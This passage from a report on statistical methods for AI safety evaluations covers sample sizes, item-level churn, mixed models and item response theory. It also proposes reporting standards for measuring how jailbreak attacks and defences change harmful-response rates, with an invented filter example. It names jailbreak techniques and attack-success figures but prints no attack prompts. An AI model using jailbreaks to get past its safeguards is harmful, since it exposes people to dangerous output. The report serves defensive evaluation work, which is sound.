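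A clean result therefore helps to distinguish some failure rates but barely helps with others. By Kaur's calculation, finding no failures on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but multiplies the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. Comparing two models at such rates is harder still. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per condition. AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting it, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, a 19% chance.

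These limits depend on what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of the prompts. The interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. An expert who adapts each of 100 attempts to the previous answers has run only one trial of the procedure, so they can't use the formula with n = 100. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and the rate may be different for ordinary users or more skilled attackers.

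### Sample sizes for common designs

Each figure is the number of different prompts in each condition. In a paired design, all conditions share the same prompts. The comparisons assume 80% power and a 5% significance level. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they also assume one run per prompt and independent prompts.

| Goal | Design | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 10% to 40% | Separate prompts | 30 |
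| Detect a fall from 50% to 40% | Separate prompts | 385 |
| Detect a fall from 10% to 5% | Separate prompts | 430 |
| Detect a 10-point change | Same prompts, 20% of items flip | 150 |
| Detect a 10-point change | As above, four runs per condition, two-thirds of the variance from prediction noise | 75 |
| Detect a 10-point change | Same prompts, one run, 20% flip, clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3 between changes | 330 |
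| Detect a 10-point difference between two independent gaps | Same prompts within each gap, 20% flip | 300 |
| Detect a 5-point difference between two independent gaps | Same prompts within each gap, 20% flip | 1,200 |
| Detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Separate prompts | 4,670 |
| Detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Same prompts, none broken | 1,600 |
| Show that a rate is below 1% with 95% confidence | No successes observed | 299 |
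| Show that a rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence | No successes observed | 2,995 |

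## What item-level analysis shows that averages hide

McNemar's test compares the number of items a defence fixed with the number it broke, but only to test whether the overall rate changed. A developer who has to repair a model also needs to know which items changed. One run per condition can't show this, because the model may answer the same item differently next time. Evaluators have to run each item several times in each condition and decide how large a change must be to count as real.

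### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face the same decision when they compare a patient's questionnaire scores before and after therapy. Their standard method is the Reliable Change Index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991. It divides the patient's change by the standard error of the difference between the two scores:

index = (second score − first score) / S_diff, where S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²).

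SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical error in one score. It equals the standard deviation of scores across patients multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the standard deviation is 10 and the reliability is 0.9 on both occasions, each SEM is 3.2 and S_diff is 4.5. A patient who hasn't truly changed will get an index beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so clinicians count a change as reliable only if it exceeds 1.96 × 4.5, or about 9 points.

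### Two model updates, item by item

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models, with benchmark items in place of patients. It compared old and new versions of two small open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Each item's score was the share of ten runs in which the model answered it correctly.

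| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Items that reliably improved | 220 (11.0%) | 306 (15.3%) |
| Items that reliably deteriorated | 206 (10.3%) | 254 (12.7%) |
| Items with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The updates raised average accuracy by only 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points, but results changed on 21% and 28% of the items, a share Cacioli calls churn. Almost as many items got worse as got better. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell in physics and rose in the other three subjects, while Qwen 3's fell in law.

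Cacioli measured accuracy, not safety, and only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If attacks produced the same pattern, an update that slightly lowered the ASR would have opened almost as many weaknesses as it closed. The study doesn't show how often updates do this.

### Checking the threshold

Cacioli calculated one SEM for each model and applied it to every item. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 items wrong in all ten runs and 524 right in all ten. Its scores on these items did not vary between runs, which lowers the pooled error. The resulting threshold for the Llama pair is a change of 0.167, so two more correct answers out of ten count as a reliable improvement.

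That threshold is far too low for items of medium difficulty. If an item's true rate is 50%, the rate measured over ten runs has a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √0.05 = 0.22, so the threshold should be 0.44, or a change of five answers out of ten. Under Cacioli's rule, an item that stays at 50% has a 50% chance of appearing to change reliably, and an item that stays at 10% has a 24% chance, compared with the nominal 5%.

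Cacioli acknowledges the problem and reports that calculating the error separately for each difficulty band classifies even more changes as reliable. He takes this as a sign that the pooled version is conservative, but that doesn't follow, because separate errors lower the threshold for items near 0% and 100% and raise it for items in the middle. The lower threshold could add more items than the higher one removes.

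Even so, most of the churn is probably real, because many changes were very large. Half of the 426 changed Llama items moved by at least five answers out of ten. Noise would produce at most about 40 changes of that size among the 952 items that were not stuck at 0% or 100% in both versions. Half of the 560 changed Qwen items moved by at least nine answers out of ten, which noise would almost never produce.

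The study's own test against chance doesn't settle how much of the churn is noise. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the improvements and deteriorations each time. For Llama, 95% of shuffles gave no more than 229 in either direction. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 426 changed items would give almost exactly the same limit, and the Qwen limit of 299 fits 560 coin tosses equally well. The shuffling therefore seems to have reversed the direction of changes without altering how many there were. Such a test can show whether changes lean towards improvement, but not whether there are more of them than noise would produce.

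By that test, Llama's 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations are both within the range of chance. The paper says that both exceeded the limit of 229, but for that comparison it uses counts of 321 and 270, which add up to 591 changed items instead of 426. Improvements and deteriorations can't both be unusually common when their total is fixed. For Qwen, the 306 improvements are slightly above the limit of 299 and the 254 deteriorations are below it.

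A better test would run the old version in two sets of ten and count how many items appear to change between them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for models that companies host online. When the same items were sent to the same model again, the typical model's results differed on 2.8% of items in a test that used a classifier as judge, and on 25% in a test whose judge scores how similar an answer is to reference answers. One hosted model's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% when the test was simply repeated, which is good evidence that the model had changed.

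Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature zero would have found for the Llama pair. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 items that the index had classed as changed. It flagged 329 items as changed, but the index had classed 83 (25%) of these as unchanged. Cacioli describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, but the 83 are only about 5% of all unchanged items. Neither method is a reference standard, because the index has its own false positives and a run at temperature zero measures a different quantity.

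### Noisy runs and real differences between models

In both updates, among the items whose scores changed, those that started low mostly improved and those that started high mostly deteriorated. Of the 454 Llama items that started between 0% and 20%, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that started between 80% and 100%, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression toward the middle, but it has three different causes.

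One explanation is that the analysis left out items that scored 0% in both versions or 100% in both, so an item that started at 0% could stay in the analysis only by rising. An item that starts at 10% also can't fall by 20 points.

Noise in the runs is another cause, but a small one here. Cacioli estimates the reliability of Llama 3's ten-run scores at 0.97. The average score is 37%, so an item that scored 10% should score about 37 − 0.97 × 27 = 11% when the same model runs it again, and more runs would shrink this one-point shift.

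The third cause is that different items are hard for the two versions, and more runs won't remove it. Suppose the items' true rates correlate at 0.8 between the versions and have the same spread in both. Items with a true rate of 10% in Llama 3 will then average about 17% in Llama 3.1. This is a real difference between the models, but it isn't evidence that the developer improved the hardest items in particular. Sorting by the new scores reverses the pattern, since items with a true rate of 10% in Llama 3.1 would have averaged 14% in Llama 3. A developer who thinks an update repaired the worst prompts should therefore sort them by the old scores and by the new ones.

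### A mixed model for attacks

Testing items one at a time is expensive. By the formula for separate samples, detecting a change from 40% to 60% on a single item takes about 95 runs in each condition. A mixed model analyses all the items together and uses what they have in common. For a set of systems tested with and without an attack, a simple version is

log-odds of a harmful response = α + β_s + γ × attack + δ_s × attack + u_i,

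where *attack* is 1 under attack and 0 at baseline, *s* is the system and *i* is the item. The evaluator picks one system as the reference, for which β and δ are zero.

- α is the reference system's log-odds at baseline on a typical item.
- β_s is how far system *s* differs from the reference at baseline.
- γ is the reference system's delta, and e^γ is its odds ratio.
- δ_s, the interaction, is how much larger or smaller system *s*'s delta is.
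- u_i is how much more or less often item *i* draws a harmful response than a typical item, across all systems and both conditions.

γ measures the attack's effect on the reference system, and δ_s measures how much more the attack harms system s. If an attack quadruples the odds for every system, γ is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) and every δ_s is zero, but the gap in percentage points still depends on each system's baseline. To get that gap, an evaluator can use the fitted model to predict each system's rate in each condition and subtract one rate from the other.

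The item term, u_i, adjusts for prompt difficulty so that a system isn't penalised for receiving harder prompts. If one system answered 200 prompts and another answered only the 100 of them on which most systems fail, the second system's raw average would look bad. The model compares the two on the prompts they share and attributes the rest of the difference to u_i. When every system answers every prompt, the item term has much the same effect as pairing.

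The item term is often large in published attack data. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a model of this type to jailbreaks that used text or images, with terms for the prompt and the participant. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. A prompt one standard deviation above average had about seven times the odds of success of a typical prompt, while the same difference between participants roughly doubled the odds. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) found less variation between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.64 in two experiments, compared with 1.92 in the earlier study.

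When items vary this much, e^γ gives the change in each item's odds but overstates the change in the overall rate. With a variance of 3.67, an attack that quadruples the odds on every item could raise the rate on a typical item from 33% to 67% but the overall rate only from about 39% to 61%, an odds ratio of 2.5. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare a coefficient from one paper with a ratio of raw rates from another.

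The coefficients are also easy to misread. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* reports that text prompts succeeded more often than multimodal ones overall, with a coefficient of 2.39. But its statistical model includes an interaction between system and prompt type, with GPT-4o as the reference system. Under the usual coding, 2.39 would be the effect for GPT-4o alone, and each other system's effect would be 2.39 plus its own interaction term.

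The simple model assumes that an attack raises the log-odds by the same amount on every item. If the attack works much better on some items than on others, the margin of error for γ will be too narrow for claims about new items. Adding the term v_i × attack lets the attack's effect vary by item.

Log-odds are also infinite when a rate is zero. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Claude gave no harmful responses in one condition, and the paper treats the resulting large contrast as descriptive only. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used a Bayesian version with 363 prompts and 18 human raters. Its prior makes coefficients beyond about 4 in either direction unlikely, which keeps such estimates finite. When there are no successes, however, the prior largely determines the estimate's size.

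### NIST AI 800-3 and HiBayES

Two government bodies have recommended mixed models for AI evaluations. One is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

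According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. By the same reasoning, one attack may do significantly better than another on 50 particular prompts but not on the wider population of prompts.

NIST also used the models to separate data noise from prediction noise. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the first, which asks about small tables of data, results were fairly consistent when a model repeated a question but varied more between questions. On the second, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, results varied less between questions and more between repetitions than on the first. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the second task.

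The item estimates can also show that assumptions about a benchmark are wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Benchmark designers who choose prompts by how dangerous or difficult they look may be making a similar mistake, although NIST studied only accuracy.

The UK AI Security Institute's version is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian framework and software package. It organises results in levels, such as items within subdomains within domains, and uses data from the other groups to inform each group's estimate. This shrinks extreme estimates from small groups towards the average.

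The first example in HiBayES combines 1,257 coding questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47%, with 6,768 reasoning questions, on which it scored 84%. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. This is sensible if the domains matter equally, but a plain average of 47% and 84% would also weight them equally. In the second example, which compares Claude with GPT-4o, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences.

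The third example is closer to a delta metric, because it estimates the effect of a condition on each system. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, and varied how much reasoning two of them did. On most tasks, a model succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, fitted these data better than a binomial one. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but didn't clearly help o1 on hard tasks.

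To test formally whether reasoning matters, they compared the beta-binomial model with a binomial model that had no reasoning term. These models differ in both their distribution and the reasoning term, so a beta-binomial model without the reasoning term would be a fairer comparison. Their advice to use beta-binomial models is still useful for attacks, which often succeed almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others.

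Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but with so little data the result depends heavily on the assumed spread between groups. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 6 of 24 prompts for one hazard and averages 5% on the others. If the evaluator fixes the standard deviation between hazards at 0.1 on the log-odds scale, the estimate for that hazard is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 19%, much closer to the raw 25%. Shrinking estimates towards the group mean improves them on average, but it can hide a hazard for which the model is unusually unsafe, which is what a safety evaluator most needs to find.

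Their rule also declares two models equivalent when one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe. Suppose one system gives 4 harmful responses to 10 prompts, with an interval of roughly 17% to 69%, and another gives 400 harmful responses to 2,000 prompts, with an interval of 18% to 22%. The rule would call them equivalent, although the first system's measured rate is twice the second's. Evaluators should instead calculate an interval for the difference itself and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

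### Item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers developed for examinations, extends the mixed model by allowing some items to separate weak and strong test-takers more sharply than others. The common two-parameter version is

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises. If θ exceeds *b* by 1, the chance of a safe response is 88% when *a* is 2 but only 62% when *a* is 0.5.

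The information an item provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a safe response. At P = 0.5, one item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1. Items that nearly every model passes or fails provide very little, so leaving them out can shorten a test. Adaptive testing software picks the most informative remaining item after each response.

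Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks, with about 5,000 items and up to 192 language models. They estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between language models' abilities, two together explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

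They then built a 25-item test for each factor and checked it on models they had not used to choose the items. The table compares each test's typical error, in percentage points, with that of 25 random items.

| Factor | Chosen items | Random items | Rank correlation with full score, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 |

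Choosing about ten items adaptively rather than at random reduced the error in estimated scores by 18% to 34% on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similarly mixed results on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items ranked held-out models in nearly the same order as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method hadn't reached it with 3,000.

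Both studies tested how well a few items reproduce a score or a ranking, but a change in score is harder to measure. If a 25-item test of refusal strictness has an error of 4.7 points in each condition and the two errors are independent, the error in the difference is 6.6 points. One model's measured change would then have to exceed about 13 points to be distinguishable from zero, and the overall gap in the MLCommons benchmark is 7.57 points. Using the same items in both conditions might cancel some of the error, but neither study tested this.

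Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that ability estimates can separate models that all score close to 100%. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the log-odds scale, which stretches small differences near 0% and 100%. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has failed one, and a second failure would lower its log-odds by about 0.7. A wide range of estimates alone therefore does not show that the test can reliably rank the safest models.

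### Objections to these tests

Examination boards can calibrate items on thousands of people, but there are far fewer language models. The analysis of common factors used 134 models and about 5,000 items, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. With so few models, some items look highly discriminating by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and measured their discrimination again in the other. The items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

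Running the same models more often doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries reduce the noise in a model's answers but add no new models to the sample. Related models may also add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and 36 of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models came from the Qwen family.

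Safety may not be a single ability either. Scores on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A defence that made a model refuse everything would raise its HarmBench score and sharply lower its OR-Bench-Hard score, and an average could show no change. The number of factors is also uncertain, because some statistical criteria favoured two and others three. The two benchmarks that define the contextual-harm factor are the only two of the eight scored by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

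The most serious objection to delta metrics is that an attack can change what an item measures. Encoding a request, for instance, makes the item also test whether the model can decode it. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning: test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applies this idea to models from different developers. For an attack, the groups would be the conditions with and without it. If the attack makes some items much harder to handle safely and leaves others unchanged, a single shift in θ doesn't describe the result.

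Suppose a model's rate of harmful responses is 10% on every item in a benchmark, and an attack raises it to 60% on a fifth of the items and has no effect on the rest. The overall rate rises by 10 points. A 25-item test with ten of the vulnerable items would show a rise of 20 points, and one with none of them would show no rise, although both tests would have matched the full benchmark before the attack.

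The way evaluators administer a test can shift ability estimates even without an attack. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on the same general-knowledge benchmark from two public leaderboards and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing procedures. An evaluator who changed the procedure along with the attack could mistake that shift for an effect of the attack.

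Short tests also become outdated. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. An item with a discrimination of 2 is most informative for a model whose ability matches its difficulty. For a model whose ability is 3 units higher, it provides about 1% as much information, because the model almost always passes. Items chosen using older models may therefore provide little information about newer and safer ones. Developers could also train their models on a short test once it became public.

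### Evidence needed before short tests can measure change

Designers would first need to show that items keep the same relative difficulty and discrimination under attack. They could fit two models, one in which the attack shifts every item equally and one in which each item has its own shift, and see which better predicts the responses of new systems. If only some items shift by the same amount, designers could use those as a common scale but would have to report the others separately.

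The designers of a short test would then need to compare the change it measures with the change on the full benchmark, using systems and attacks that played no part in choosing the items. The two changes should match, with an error that is small compared with the real differences between systems. A high correlation between baseline scores isn't enough. The comparison should include models released after the designers chose the items, because evaluators will mostly use the test on new models.

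Running the short test twice on the same system, with no attack or defence added, would show whether scores change even when the system hasn't. Designers of adaptive tests should also compare two approaches, reusing the same items under attack and choosing new ones. New items may suit the system's changed behaviour better, but any error in their estimated difficulty would affect the measured change.

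## What a report should contain for its comparison to be checked

Item-level analysis needs the result for every prompt in every condition, but published comparisons rarely include these results. They usually give two percentages, or just the change between them, so readers have to trust the underlying results.

### What evaluators publish now

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only score, typically without a confidence interval. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. Thirty-six distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those base the distinction on earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

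The same paper contains an error that readers can find only because it prints the underlying numbers. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating real exposure by multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. For violence and extremism, they list a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which gives about 0.15%, but their table has 1.15%. For sexual content, their inputs give 0.90% and the table has 0.12%. The two results seem to have been swapped, although even then they don't match exactly.

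*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric it checked, 96.5% were missing at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% were missing the temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside party's entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, while the developer's included none.

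Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those their results differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sample size.

These figures describe a database that mostly covers capability tests, and a setting missing from the database may still be reported in the original paper. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, but this is weak evidence that no plans existed, since the platform may have had no source for the links.

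### What existing guidance asks for

The closest thing to an official standard in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST invited comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's list of AI news still showed no final version in early December.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators reporting results quantify both prediction noise and data noise, consider publishing item-level results alongside the averages, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It focuses on capabilities, though NIST notes that many of the practices also suit properties such as robustness.

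The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They ran 14 models five times on each task and argue that two models can have the same accuracy even though one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. In their comment, they ask for the variance between runs on each task, the severity of failures, and the change in performance when evaluators reword the instructions. The last of these is a delta metric, but they don't ask for a margin of error on it.

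*Best Practice* (2026), a July guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends grading all compared outputs by the same criteria and checking automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. But it excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, the two subjects that someone reporting on a defence most needs help with. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a further draft for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies also measure a change, because they compare what people can do with an AI system and without it.

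Research papers on attacks address the problem more directly. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to state the threat model and the rule for counting attempts behind each ASR. These details help readers judge whether two rates are comparable, but not how precisely they were measured. The researchers also point out that a drug with a better survival rate isn't superior if its side effects are bad enough. For a defence, the corresponding side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests.

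Beyer and colleagues ask for stated uncertainty, full datasets and a documented rule for choosing any subset. They also want a defence to be trained and tested on separate data, because a model trained on prompts like those in the test will look more robust than it is. The interval they calculate as an example is for a single rate, not for a difference between rates.

The proposal to report success across attack configurations comes from Maple and colleagues, in a paper separate from the MLCommons work. They would have researchers list the ASR of every configuration tested, the best, the mean, the share of prompts that at least one configuration broke, and a score they call the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

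(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

Researchers tested 36 configurations of bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B. The best had a success rate of 17% and the mean was 2.7%, so the gap between them, as a share of the best, was 0.84. For 43% of the prompts, at least one configuration succeeded. The large gap shows that the best result is untypical, but its size, like the mean, depends on which configurations the researchers include. It also describes an attack under only one condition. To evaluate a defence, developers should report each configuration's success rate with and without the defence, because a filter may stop the best-known configuration and miss the others.

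Kaur starts from the claim that a developer wants to make. Suppose the choice is between a harm rate *p* and a lower rate *rp*, and the test finds no harmful responses. To divide the odds of the higher rate by a factor *k*, the test needs roughly

n = ln(k) / [p(1 − r)]

prompts. Halving the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes about 138. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can do even that once the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, and Kaur argues that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence. They can do this calculation before they run anything. It applies to clean results, though, and not to a measured change, and it assumes that the prompts are independent.

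### A minimum report

Each of these proposals covers part of what can go wrong. A fuller list includes what a reader needs to rule out each error that can create a false delta or hide a real one.

| What to report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Both rates, as counts | Whether another form of delta would give a different impression, and whether a floor or ceiling limited the change |
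| The definition of success, and the attempts per prompt in each condition | Whether the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity |
| The rule for choosing prompts, attacks and settings, and the models involved | Whether regression to the mean or tuning on one model explains the change |
| Human labels for random flagged and unflagged responses in each condition | Whether the judge's errors created or hid the change |
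| A 95% interval for the paired difference, allowing for related prompts | Whether chance could explain the change |
| The number of items fixed and broken | Whether a small net change hides many larger ones |
| Repeated runs of each item in both conditions | How many of those flips are prediction noise |
| Refusals of harmless requests in each condition | Whether the defence simply makes the model refuse more |

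The list also applies to attacks, though the last row matters less. The plain requests should get as many attempts as the attack does.

### An invented defence

In this invented example, the developer of a prompt filter called Hedgerow announces that it cuts jailbreak success by 75%. The developer ran one attack once on each of 600 harmful requests without the filter, then switched the filter on and reran the attack on the 200 requests where it had succeeded. It succeeded again on 50 of them.

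The developer then draws 400 new requests from the same source, without looking at any results, and runs the attack ten times on each request in each condition. People label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses from each condition. The developer also sends the model 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Measurement | Without Hedgerow | With Hedgerow | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
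| Successful attempts, by the judge's count | 1,332 of 4,000 (33.3%) | 560 of 4,000 (14.0%) | Down 19.3 points (17.0 to 21.6) |
| Flagged responses that people found harmful | 92 of 100 | 80 of 100 | |
| Unflagged responses that people found harmful | 2 of 100 | 4 of 100 | |
| Success rate per attempt, corrected with these labels | 32% | 15% | Down 17 points (13 to 22) |
| Requests with at least one success in ten attempts, by the judge's count | 292 of 400 (73%) | 232 of 400 (58%) | Down 15 points (11 to 19) |
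| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 500 (4%) | 55 of 500 (11%) | Up 7 points (5 to 9) |

The original 75% came mostly from the baseline. When the developer reruns the 200 selected requests without the filter, the attack succeeds on 120 of them instead of 200, so the filter's reduction is 58% on that set, and it is also 58% on the new requests. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers this to 54%, and against an attacker with ten attempts the reduction is about 21%. The ten-attempt figures still include the judge's false positives, so somebody should check the flagged responses before relying on those figures.

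In the first run of each condition, Hedgerow fixed 100 items and broke 22. Noise could easily account for the 22, because between two runs without the filter, 54 items change in one direction and 52 in the other. Without the repeated runs, a reader could mistake the 22 for requests that the filter made more dangerous.

The 7-point increase in refusals is more serious than it looks if harmless requests are common. If a service receives 20 harmless requests of this kind for every attack, then for every 100 attacks Hedgerow prevents about 17 harmful responses and causes about 140 extra refusals. Some services would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, but neither could learn of it from the original announcement.

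An accurate headline would be that Hedgerow cut this attack's success rate from about 32% to 15% per attempt, while the model refused 7% more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. It would also have to include that the attack still succeeded on 58% of the harmful requests within ten attempts, by the judge's count. These results cover only one attack, which nobody had adapted to get past the filter.

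### Computing cost and small studies

The full Hedgerow test used 8,000 attack responses, ten times as many as the original, plus 1,000 responses to harmless requests and 400 human labels. Some academic groups couldn't afford that, but most of the improvement doesn't require a test that large. Running 400 new requests once in each condition takes 800 responses, as many as the original test used. This smaller test would have found the same fall of about 19 points, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Reporting the counts, the selection rule and the numbers of fixed and broken items requires no further testing. Tests on harmless requests also add little work, as Beyer and colleagues point out, because each request needs only one response.

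They also argue that a small test can increase the total work for the field. If each paper uses its own subset and settings, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method, and sometimes retrain models, before they can compare results.

Small exploratory studies are still worth publishing. A researcher who breaks a model on 3 of 20 prompts, and can reproduce the result, has shown that the weakness exists. Kaur notes that clean results are almost no evidence about whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, whereas one reproduced output nearly settles the question. A small study needs to report its counts and where its prompts came from, but it doesn't need a precise delta and shouldn't advertise one. Beyer and colleagues, who propose small development sets, acknowledge the danger that reviewers will come to accept results from small sets as sufficient and nobody will run the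 full test. They want the benchmark's documentation to state which claims each size of test can support, and reviewers to enforce those limits.

### Open data and misuse

A reader could check a comparison most thoroughly with the prompts, responses and code. For jailbreaks, publishing this material would also give attackers working tools. Publication can damage the benchmark too, because developers can train their models on the prompts or tune the models to score well with the judge.

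MLCommons publishes each system's grade and Resilience Gap, but it pools results across systems before reporting them by hazard or category of attack. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

They also withhold each system's results by hazard until they can give margins of error, a condition that a member organisation proposed for results this sensitive. More seeds alone wouldn't meet this condition, because the judge's error rate is above target and the judge returns only a verdict of violating or not, so any margin would reflect only sampling error.

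The policy will differ by hazard once the measurements improve. For indiscriminate weapons, where the need for specialised knowledge holds attackers back, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish more than pooled results. For child sexual exploitation, they expect in future to publish results for each system, which child-safety experts advised them would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

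MLCommons is right to withhold numbers until they have a margin of error, but it publishes each system's overall gap without one, and buyers are more likely to use that figure than any other. A margin that covered only sampling error would be too narrow, but readers would at least know the smallest uncertainty they should assume. MLCommons could publish that margin, the number of items that flipped each way, and the correlation between responses to the same seed without revealing anything about the prompts.

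For everything else, Maple and colleagues rely on controlled access. MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records, and authorised auditors and researchers can examine them under supervision. So far this has included a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. A review by an auditor from outside the consortium, free to publish the results, would be more convincing.

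### Item-level outcomes without the prompts

An evaluator can release more than pooled rates without giving full access, by publishing a table with one row per response. Each row would identify the seed by a random code and give the system, the condition, the run number and the judge's verdict, but no text. If every attack was run on every seed, the MLCommons table would have about 25,000 rows. Anyone could use it to calculate paired intervals, count flips, allow for related prompts and test whether the gaps can rank the larger systems.

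Removing the text alone doesn't make such a table safe. If the table included codes for the hazards, a reader could add up the rows for each code and match the totals to the pooled rates that MLCommons has published, since no two hazards have the same pair of rates. That would expose the results by system and hazard that MLCommons withheld. Codes for the attacks would create a similar problem. The seeds also come from a public set of prompts, and all eight systems are open-weight, so a determined reader could run the prompts on those systems and try to identify some seeds by which systems failed on them.

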